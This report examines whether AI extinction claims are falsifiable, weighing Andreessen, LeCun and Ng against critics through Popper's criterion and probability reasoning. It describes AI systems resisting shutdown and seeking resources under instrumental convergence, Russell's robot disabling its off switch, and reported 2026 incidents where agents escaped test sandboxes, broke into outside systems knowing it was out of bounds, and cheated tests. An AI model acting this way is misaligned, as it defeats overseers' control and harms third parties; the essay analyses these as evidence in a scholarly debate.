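# The charge that AI doom claims are unscientific and untestable: Andreessen, LeCun, Ng and their critics

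## AI doom claims and the meaning of falsifiability

A doom claim is any claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will, or with substantial probability may, cause human extinction. This report uses the term neutrally, as some leading AI researchers make such claims and others reject them. Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, which also includes the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some critics call doom claims unscientific as well as wrong, arguing that nobody can say what observation would count against them. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which doom claim they mean.

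### The misalignment argument

Many doom claims lean on a worry about misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its makers did not intend. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and it can act in the world as well as answer questions.
2. The system has goals that its makers did not intend. Developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They train it until its behaviour looks right, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.
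3. Whatever the goals are, the system has reason to stay switched on and to gain resources. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. A system set on proving theorems and a system set on raising a company's profits would both do better with more computers, and neither would get anything done after a shutdown.
4. People try to correct the system or turn it off. They fail, because it plans better than they do, and it goes on to use the world for its own ends in ways that leave no room for human life.

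No step in the argument for AI doom requires malice. Nielsen (2025) gives a common short version in *ASI existential risk*: chimpanzees have reason to be wary of humans, and humans have the same reason to be wary of building something more capable than themselves.

Every step has its doubters. On step 2, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That is a striking admission from someone in that job, but it doesn't settle the step, because the lack of a plan does not show that the goals would go wrong or that wrong goals would be lethal.

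Misalignment is also only one of the routes that worry people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes humans losing control of very powerful AI from humans turning it into a weapon. Nielsen thinks the weapon route matters more. His main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. He argues that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. A critic who refutes the four steps has therefore answered the argument about misalignment, but not the one about weapons.

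### The statement of May 2023 and three critics

The critics were answering a one-sentence warning published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also records that no leaders from Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023) put the total number of signatories at more than 350.

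The sentence contains no date, probability or mechanism. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers kept the sentence brief to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. The signatories endorsed a policy priority, which presupposes some risk of extinction without estimating it.

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In a June 2023 essay, he called warnings of AI doom non-scientific and asked what would falsify them.

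Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued that it was too early to discuss making superhuman AI safe because nobody yet had a design for such a system. He has since left Meta to found an AI company, AMI Labs, and his view has not softened. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

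Andrew Ng helped start the research team Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, and later founded AI Fund, which builds AI start-ups. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he called such warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Ng also accuses the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation.

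All three critics have money or careers in AI, and so do many of the signatories. Nielsen thinks self-interest is too glib an explanation for either side's views, because many of the people worried about AI have passed up fortunes, and the sceptics care more about staying alive than about getting rich.

The distance between the camps is easier to grasp in numbers. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within a decade. That is at least a million times Ng's figure, for a tenth of the time. Part of the reason may be that the misalignment argument needs every one of its steps, so differences multiply. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 56% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, arrives at 10% for the whole chain. Someone who gives each step a little under 2% arrives at one in 10 million. (The equal steps are only an illustration, and both men's figures cover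 extinction by any route.)

### What Popper meant by falsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory must be falsifiable to count as science. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by an amount that astronomers could measure during an eclipse. If their photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Freud's and Adler's theories faced no such risk. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child, and found that either theory could explain both men's behavior equally easily.

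Karl Popper concluded that a good scientific theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that a theory which no conceivable event could refute is not scientific. Testability comes in degrees, and a theory that forbids more is more exposed to refutation. He called vague prediction a soothsayer's trick.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the standard illustration, "all swans are white". This sentence rules out black swans, so a single black swan refutes it, but no number of white swans can prove it, because the next might be black. A single sighting would verify "there exists a black swan", but no failed search could refute it, because the bird might be on another lake or might hatch next year. Adding a place and a time makes the claim refutable, since a search of the lake could show that "there is a black swan on this lake today" is false.

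Scientists almost never draw a prediction from a theory alone. They also make assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and whatever else might interfere, and when the prediction fails they can blame one of those assumptions instead of the theory. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path calculated from Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper approved of this rescue because it produced a new prediction that could have failed. He criticized the Marxists because, in his view, they explained away the survival of capitalism without predicting anything new.

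Both sides of the AI dispute can explain away failed predictions. Suppose a researcher predicts, from instrumental convergence, that a certain AI system will resist shutdown, and the system shuts down normally. The researcher can answer that the system was not capable enough. That answer is reasonable only if the researcher also specifies how capable a system must be before resistance is expected, because otherwise they could give the same answer after every failed test.

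In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. LeCun, a sceptic who expects AI systems to stay under control, told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes (the closed test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right, and his explanation can be tested, because it implies that well-built sandboxes should put an end to such break-ins. Some evidence suggests that poor sandboxes are only part of the explanation. Anthropic at first attributed three similar incidents of its own mainly to operational failures. After finding a fourth, it concluded that faulty test set-ups had made the incidents possible and that its models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead (Hall 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction.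 Security experts see a familiar fight*).

Popper's criterion separates science from non-science, not truth from falsehood. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, and false. Popper wrote that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth", and he thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that he thought even myths could help knowledge grow. A theory's status can also change. On Popper's account, Copernicus's Sun-centred system at first made no prediction that could have refuted it, and became scientific once later astronomers worked out how to test it. Showing that a doom claim is unfalsifiable therefore does not show that it is false, or even improbable, nor does it give anyone a reason to believe it.

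### Three forms of doom claim

"AI could cause extinction" has the same logical form as "there exists a black swan". It sets no date, so reaching 2100 without disaster would not refute it. The critics are right that this form of the claim cannot be falsified. Its denial, "AI will never cause extinction", is falsifiable by Popper's criterion because it rules out an event, just as "all swans are white" does. This advantage means little, however, because nobody would survive to observe the refutation.

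A bare claim that something exists can become more informative when it is part of a theory. The claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists did little to help chemists find it. They found the element, hafnium, after the physicist Niels Bohr had deduced several of its properties. Similarly, the claim that AI could cause extinction becomes more testable when its defenders propose a mechanism, because people can look for parts of that mechanism, such as resistance to shutdown, in existing systems.

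*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends a version of a much bolder claim, that any superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone. A single such superintelligence that left people alive would refute the claim, which is a virtue by Popper's standard. But if the claim is true, nobody would survive the test to record the result, so only a refutation could ever be published. Popper's criterion concerns whether an observation could contradict a claim, and it doesn't help decide whether the experiment is worth running.

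The claim also needs fixed definitions and a deadline. Without them, a defender could respond to a harmless case by saying that the system was not really a superintelligence, that its makers had used new methods, or that the killing was still to come. The last reply is the hardest to rule out. "For every superintelligence there comes a later day on which everyone is dead" is not falsifiable at all, because survival for a year or a century would not contradict it. Popper asked the psychoanalysts for the same precision, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

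Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10% within a decade does have a deadline. He posted it as a personal view in September 2026, in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic in alarm. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", so the harmlessness of present systems is no evidence against him. As GDN Online noted, he did not spell out how extinction would come about. Axios urged readers to take the insiders seriously but called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

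That is nearly right for a single forecast. If Hubinger's estimate is read as exactly 10% and humanity is alive in September 2036, that outcome had a probability of 0.9 on his figure and was practically certain on Ng's. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival, is about 0.9. A reader who started at even odds between the two men would move from 50% to about 47% for Hubinger, so ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against his estimate. For a forecaster who had said 99%, the ratio would be 0.01, and the same reader would move from 50% to about 1%.

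A long record of forecasts can count against a forecaster, even though no run of results strictly contradicts a probability, since any streak of luck is possible. Popper's answer for physics was a rule of method that scientists treat extremely improbable results as refutations if they can reproduce them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were sound, the probability of that would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 1 in 38,000, and most people would stop trusting the forecaster. Such records are often graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, so a lower average is better.

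A forecaster's record can include at most one extinction. The other entries must be forecasts about different things, such as the abilities of next year's models, and it is an auxiliary assumption that accuracy on those carries over to forecasts of human extinction. Ng's figure has the same problem as Hubinger's. It is, if anything, harder to check, because at odds of one in 10 million, a forecaster would need about 10 million comparable cases to expect even one event.

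## Andreessen's argument that doom claims are not science

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He wrote it with legislators in mind, explaining that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Extinction is the first of five supposed risks that he takes up. Andreessen (2023) argues that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is confused, asks three questions that he thinks its defenders cannot answer, and gives three explanations of why they believe it anyway.

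### The category error

Andreessen thinks "AI wants to kill us" is a category error. Such an error ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as in "the number seven is asleep". He argues that animals, including humans, have motives because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival, and that AI has no such history. It is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own and control, and he thinks it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He concludes that AI has no goals and so cannot want to kill anyone.

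Andreessen is right that nobody should assume a machine has an animal's survival instinct just because it is intelligent. But the misalignment argument is that even without such an instinct, a system would avoid shutdown because shutdown would interfere with whatever else it is doing. This reasoning applies to a theorem prover as much as to an animal. To rebut it, Andreessen needs the stronger claim that software cannot pursue goals in any sense.

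That claim could be a definition or a prediction. If only living things can have goals by definition, then AI has none, but we can't use that definition to predict what AI systems will do. A chess program does not want to win in that sense, but it can still beat a human player. If he means that AI systems will never behave as though they had goals of their own, he is making a prediction that observation could refute. He seems to believe this too, since he told the podcaster Jordan Harbinger that AI will not become autonomous, particularly artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most of what a human mind can. But a prediction needs evidence, and the comparison with a toaster doesn't provide any.

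The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that its picture of AI keeps shifting. It first describes an AI tutor as infinitely patient and compassionate, but treats AI as only code when it turns to extinction. Andreessen could answer that "patient" is shorthand for how the tutor behaves, since it keeps answering a child's questions no matter how many there are. That seems fair, but then his opponents can also use "wants" as shorthand for how an AI behaves.

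Harm doesn't require a wish to harm, either. The Chernobyl reactor melted down even though its engineers didn't want it to and the reactor itself had no wishes. Andreessen would presumably reply that people control AI. Jacobs doubts this, because chatbots have already done things their makers did not plan, such as inventing court rulings and insisting they were real. Fake rulings are very far from extinction, but they show that building and owning a system does not guarantee control over it. Andreessen can't assume that people will keep control of much more capable systems, because that is what is in dispute.

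*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, published by Point Nine, a venture capital firm that also invests in start-ups using AI, criticizes the same passage. It jokes that Andreessen's sentence about AI not wanting anything could win a prize for its density of questionable assumptions. It doesn't list them, but I count at least three: only living things have goals, no machine will ever count as living, and a system that does not want to kill people will not kill them. Its paperclip example challenges the third. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips without wanting anyone dead. The example shows that Andreessen's inference is invalid, but not that anyone is likely to build such a system.

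### From three questions to a policy

Andreessen calls the position of people who want to restrict AI non-scientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complains that the main answer he hears is that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen.

These questions are the best part of the essay. Neither reply deals with them, and both are too harsh on Andreessen. Point Nine treats the line about AI not wanting anything as all he offers on the issue itself, and Jacobs thinks he "just called names".

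Andreessen leaves some of the argument unstated. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

1. No possible observation would count against doom claims.
2. A claim that no observation could count against is not science.
3. Drastic policies must rest on science.
4. So governments should refuse drastic policies that rest on doom claims.

Andreessen's conclusion is about what governments should do, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still believe that AI will probably kill everyone. Even if doom claims are unfalsifiable, the argument has a problem because it relies on two different meanings of "science".

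The claim that a major earthquake will one day strike San Francisco has no date and so cannot be falsified, like the bare claim that AI could cause extinction. But the earthquake claim is very well supported, and California is right to write its building codes with it in mind. If "science" means falsifiable claims, unfalsifiable claims are by definition not science, but the rule that drastic policies must rest on science would threaten those codes. If "science" means claims with good evidence behind them, the rule is sensible, but some unfalsifiable claims, including the one about the earthquake, count as science, so neither meaning makes both premises acceptable.

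Andreessen has a good reply. People believe the earthquake claim because the city has had major earthquakes before and because geologists have a well-tested theory of how faults slip. Doom claims have no theory of that quality behind them. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely find out by experiment, so they did the calculation instead and were satisfied that the atmosphere would not burn. They could do this because they already knew a lot of the relevant nuclear physics. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence, which counts equally against people who are sure of doom and people who are sure of safety.

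Governments often have to act before the evidence is in, and Andreessen has himself been furious with them for not being ready. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded in June 2023, he recalled what led him to write "It's Time to Build" in April 2020. New York City had run out of protective gear for hospital staff and was asking people to donate rain ponchos. At that point, he said, it was not yet clear how much the coronavirus spread through the air, and he now believes that the gowns probably did nothing. Wanting them was still reasonable, because gowns are cheap and the danger was urgent. He objects to the later period, when in his view the science had become clear but the policies did not change. He calls the six-foot distancing rule made up. His account of the science is open to challenge, particularly his claim that masks were useless, but his complaint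 suggests that governments should act early when a precaution is a small burden and ask for better evidence as the burden grows, which is a better principle than the one in his AI essay.

Some rough arithmetic supports that principle. The expected loss of life is the probability of extinction multiplied by the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Andrew Ng's figure of one in 10 million gives an expected loss of 800 lives over a century, while Evan Hubinger's 10% gives 800 million within a decade. A ban on the most advanced systems might look justified on Hubinger's figure, but on Ng's even the budget for a modest programme of safety testing would need justifying. The choice of policy depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, and the more drastic the policy, the more damage a wrong estimate does. Without some demand for tests, anyone could justify any policy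 by claiming a high enough probability of extinction.

I think this is the best reading of Andreessen's point, and it makes the point a strong one. His examples of what the other side wants are a ban on AI development and military air strikes on data centres. Anyone who asks governments to risk a war should have stronger grounds than a chain of plausible steps. But the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the air strikes, in March 2023, as a last resort for enforcing an international ban, and Jacobs points out that he is hardly a typical critic of AI. The extinction statement said only that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Governments could act on that by requiring companies to test their systems and report the results, which needs much weaker grounds than risking a war.

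### How would anyone know that danger was near?

Since 2023, AI companies have given a partial answer to Andreessen's question about the danger zone. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar documents by May 2024. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer says in advance it will add safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

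The companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them, which is a weakness. Anthropic's tests can still reveal a dangerous ability, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if they do.

Thresholds also answer only the question about warning signs, not Andreessen's question about what would falsify the hypothesis. Crossing the weapons threshold shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, but falls well short of showing that extinction is likely. If a model stays below the threshold, we still learn little about its successors.

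The weapons threshold concerns a danger that Andreessen acknowledges. Later in the essay, he agrees that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will find AI useful, and he counts making a bioweapon among the crimes it might assist. His remedies are existing criminal law and the use of AI for defence. The threat of prison would do little to deter the doomsday cult in Michael Nielsen's example, whose members expect to die with everyone else. AI-assisted defence might work, and Andreessen says there is "no question" that a world full of AI could be much safer than the present one with enough effort. He doesn't say what would falsify this forecast.

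### Motives and the cult charge

Andreessen says he would not normally question his opponents' motives, but makes an exception because he considers their position so extreme. He offers three explanations for it.

Andreessen argues that some of the people building AI warn about it as a way of boasting. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Others, he says, are "paid to be doomers" because they work as AI safety experts or risk researchers. He describes the rest as a cult, one of many that California has produced, and places it in the old tradition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society and reward the faithful. To show the fit, he copies a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and inserts AI terms in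 square brackets.

Andreessen's explanations cover everyone who warns about AI. In his account, a person who warns about AI while building it is showing off, a person paid by a safety institute is doing it for the money, and a person who gains nothing is in the cult. Jacob Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic in alarm, would presumably go in the last group. Popper criticised Freud's and Adler's theories because they could likewise explain whatever a person did. Andreessen doesn't say how he would recognise someone who was warning about AI because the evidence had convinced them.

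The Wikipedia definition of millenarianism is also broad enough that a hostile editor could make it fit Andreessen by adding words in square brackets. He predicts a coming transformation, with a tutor for every child, a golden age for the arts and perhaps a "material utopia", and he ends with a tribute to legends and heroes.

Even if AI doomers were a cult, their claims could still be true. A doomsday cult at the foot of a volcano may be right that it will erupt, and the way to find out is to study the volcano. Jacobs makes essentially this objection, arguing that it is no answer to shout that people are in a cult when the question is whether AI will kill us all. His objection carries more weight because he has no stake in the doomers being right. He sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, yet he finds Andreessen's argument for that conclusion worthless.

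The charge could legitimately affect how far to trust people's testimony. To use invented numbers, suppose an independent expert would warn of danger with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a reader who started at even odds should move to 80% on hearing the warning. Now suppose a cult member would give the warning with probability 0.95 in either case. The ratio is 1, and the reader should stay at 50%. The cult member's warning is therefore not evidence of either danger or safety. If all of the 350 or more people who signed the extinction statement had taken their view from the same small circle, their agreement would also count for little more than one person's testimony.

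To use the charge in this way, Andreessen would have to show that the signatories picked up their beliefs from one another. He concedes that the cult has "pulled in" some actual industry experts and treats this as a sign of its reach, but it could equally be a sign that they found the arguments good. Readers can also examine an argument without trusting the person who makes it.

Andreessen made a better case against expert testimony later that month, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Marc Andreessen*, 2023) that senior scientists and technologists have a "catastrophically bad" track record when they make moral judgments about the use of their technology. Historians could check this by listing such judgments and how they turned out. But the claim is about moral judgments, and much of what Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio say concerns what AI systems will be able to do, where their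 record might be better. The claim also applies to Andreessen, a technologist who calls the development of AI a "moral obligation".

Andreessen also has a financial interest in AI. His firm invests in it, and he sits on the board of Meta, which builds AI models, according to his a16z biography, *Marc Andreessen*. Jacobs remarks that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen gets paid. When Ben Thompson of Stratechery said he was wary of investors who talk up what they own, Andreessen joked that all the other guests were "pure as the driven snow". He is right that other people have interests too, but the point is awkward for someone who tells readers to discount the people paid to worry. Financial interest also doesn't predict opinion very well, since Point Nine is a venture capital firm too and disagreed with him.

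### Andreessen's own forecasts

Andreessen's own forecasts do poorly by the standard of testability he sets for doom claims. He writes that every child will have an AI tutor but gives no date, so a child without one in 2100 would not prove him wrong. The same is true of his hopes that AI will help cure all diseases and reach the stars. His claim that technology does not destroy jobs "and never will" is bolder, because mass unemployment caused by AI would refute it. But he adds the condition that the market must function normally and people must be free to introduce the technology. Every economy has some regulation, so if the jobs disappeared he could blame the regulators. To make the forecast testable, he would have to say in advance how much regulation an economy can have before the forecast no longer applies.

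Andreessen bases a drastic policy on these forecasts. He wants companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". If drastic policies must be based on science, this one must be too. He might answer that only people who want to forbid something have to justify their position. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't a scientific one, and it is weaker when an activity may endanger people who never agreed to it.

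By 2026, Andreessen rated AI's abilities much higher than the word "toaster" suggests, but he was no more worried. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached human level. The firm's introduction to that conversation, Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), gives his view that the long-term impact will be "overwhelmingly positive". In June, in Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he attributed many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

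In April he had made a different argument, which a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises: utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people in it. This claim is more useful than the one about category errors, because people can measure the pace of change. A forecast of how many companies will have handed a given kind of work to AI by a given year would test it. But it answers fears about jobs better than fears about extinction. Billions of people may be slow to change how they work, but the misalignment argument requires only that one developer build one system nobody can control.

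## LeCun and Ng: the argument that the danger is speculative

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are usually listed with Marc Andreessen among people who dismiss doom claims, but their main objection is different. Andreessen's questions about falsification amount to a charge that the claims are untestable, meaning that no observation could count against them. LeCun and Ng object that the claims are speculative, meaning that nobody has evidence for them yet, or premature, meaning that they concern a system that does not exist, so nobody can study its safety.

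A claim can be speculative, premature or untestable without being the other two. The idea that something lives in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa is speculative, but a probe could test it. Fears about jet airliners were premature in 1930, but by 1960 anyone could check them against accident figures. Evidence can settle a speculative claim, and a premature one can be checked later, but an untestable claim has to be reworded before anyone can test it. A critic who calls doom claims premature has more or less conceded that they are testable, since he expects there to be something to test later.

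LeCun mainly argues that the worry is premature, but also that it is wrong. Ng, too, began by calling the worry premature. He later called doom claims speculative, and he comes close to Andreessen's argument when he complains about having to prove a negative.

### LeCun's turbojet

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". According to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), he had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought it would take many years. He compared asking how to make such machines safe to asking the same about turbojets in 1930, before they existed. Turbojets later became extremely reliable. He said any AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't ...".

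The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but worrying about his design then would not have saved the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had weakened their cabins, which engineers discovered by testing another cabin in a water tank until it burst. LeCun can fairly say that aviation became safe through building, testing and repairing. When he used the analogy again in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, the editors inserted a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Airlines could learn from those crashes, but people who make doom claims think that the first bad failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

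LeCun told TIME that nobody would build a superintelligence and switch it on without testing it, just as no airline in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested jet. He also sees no link between intelligence and wanting power. He says orangutans are clever but have no desire to dominate anybody, and he thinks humans have that desire only because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies.

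This is a better argument than Andreessen's toaster comparison, because LeCun grants that machines may become very capable. But it doesn't address the misalignment claim that machines would seek power because power is useful, even without an inborn drive. LeCun had already heard that reply in 2019.

### The coffee robot

That year LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* telling readers not to fear the Terminator. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, disagreed with them on Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

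Russell described a toy model in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person first. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, a robot that goes straight for the coffee expects to earn 1 − p, while one that presses the button first earns 1. A robot that maximises its reward therefore presses the button whenever p is above zero, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

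LeCun said he understood this perfectly well, but that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. Such a safeguard works in Russell's model. If disabling a person carries a penalty c, pressing the button earns the robot only 1 − c, so it leaves the person alone as long as c is larger than p.

Zador added, as reassurance, that a robot powerful enough to kill everyone could just as well put a forcefield around its off switch and hurt nobody. Russell pointed out that designers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off, and LeCun's penalty does nothing to prevent one. Blocking the switch disables no one, so the robot avoids the penalty and still earns the full reward of 1. The designers need a second penalty for blocking the switch, and perhaps a third for the next workaround. Richard Mallah, another participant, said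 there were too many such caveats for anyone to write them all in.

LeCun answered that nobody has to get the list right the first time. People can add terms when problems appear, as legislators do with laws, and he argued that changing a machine's objective is easier than changing a person's. If that failed, they could build a second AI solely to stop the first. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell cited this as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

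Both men are right about Facebook, but the example doesn't settle their disagreement because it doesn't show whether a much more powerful system would be corrected in time. Bengio doubted that it would. He argued that mistakes by weak agents do limited, local damage, while stronger agents are better at exploiting flaws in their objectives and cause more harm by doing so, which leaves less time to react. He guessed that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell might not, though they hadn't given that figure themselves. If the other 0.1% meant extinction, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, and the risk would be 10,000 times Ng's estimate.

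A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, says that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the debate. Some of it comes from mixing up two questions. Russell was showing what follows if designers give a machine a bad objective, and LeCun was predicting that they won't do so.

In the same thread, LeCun argued that the debate was premature. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that his argument covers any system that optimises a fixed objective, however it works inside. LeCun objected that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained the systems in advance, he said, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. He knew of no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the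 real world.

### Leaky sandboxes

LeCun has never been entirely consistent about whether it is too early to address the danger. He told TIME that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system, but also that he has thought for years about making one safe and believes he knows how. He proposes hard-wiring objectives so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. If he can do useful safety work on a machine that doesn't exist, so can Bengio and Russell. He may mean only that researchers should start early and legislators should wait. That position is reasonable but much milder than his remark about angels.

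LeCun's view of the timing depends on his low opinion of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots and agents. In February 2026 he told a conference in India that superintelligence will certainly come, "but not through LLMs" (ThePrint, *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*). In May he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and would not reach human level for quite a while (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). He also called extinction fears "extremely destructive", because some high-school students believe them and become depressed. That is a reason to be careful when talking to teenagers about extinction, but it doesn't show that the fears are wrong.

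The forecast about LLMs is falsifiable, because a superintelligence built on an LLM would refute it. The remark about reasoning now looks wrong. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had settled whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, a mathematical problem with a $1 million prize. LeCun could reply that proving theorems is very different from understanding the physical world, the ability he most often says LLMs lack. He ought to name a physical task that no LLM will manage by a given year.

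In an October interview with Forlini, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for the July break-in at Hugging Face and said the agents had only done as they were asked. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity.

The Batch, the newsletter of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reviewed the evidence at the end of that month, and its *Halloween 2026* (2026) gives LeCun a good deal of support. Hugging Face analysed the 17,600 actions that the agents took in its systems and traced most of them to buggy test set-ups and monitoring. But OpenAI also blamed training that had reinforced cheating, a fault in the agents themselves that would remain even in a perfect sandbox. The Batch adds that the agents recognised the break-in as out of bounds and went ahead anyway. OpenAI had asked them only to pass a test, and they found their own means of doing so, much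 as Russell's robot does when told to fetch the coffee.

LeCun's explanation also weakens his older argument. In 2019 he compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" In 2026 he said that a leading company tested its agents in "horribly designed" enclosures. If he is right, safeguards that are easy to describe can still be missing when they matter, which casts doubt on his assurance that sensible people will include them. He can point out that no catastrophe followed and that the companies have since strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic has cut all its internal tests off from the live internet until it can rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI says it has done the same for its riskier research environments.

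Those changes make his explanation testable only if LeCun says beforehand what counts as a well-built sandbox. Otherwise anyone could blame the sandbox after any escape, since every escape proves it had a hole. He could, for example, require that independent security experts attack it for a month and judge it sound. If agents kept escaping from sandboxes that met this standard, he should give up the view that poor engineering is the whole explanation. A better test would be a machine with the hard-wired objectives he recommends. He would lose his main reason for confidence if it violated them. If such machines kept to their objectives under determined attack, people worried about misalignment should worry less.

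### Ng and the missing mechanism

In his best-known remark, from 2015, Ng compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the worry was premature, since nobody had set foot there. Russell later answered that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison now fits better, because several AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

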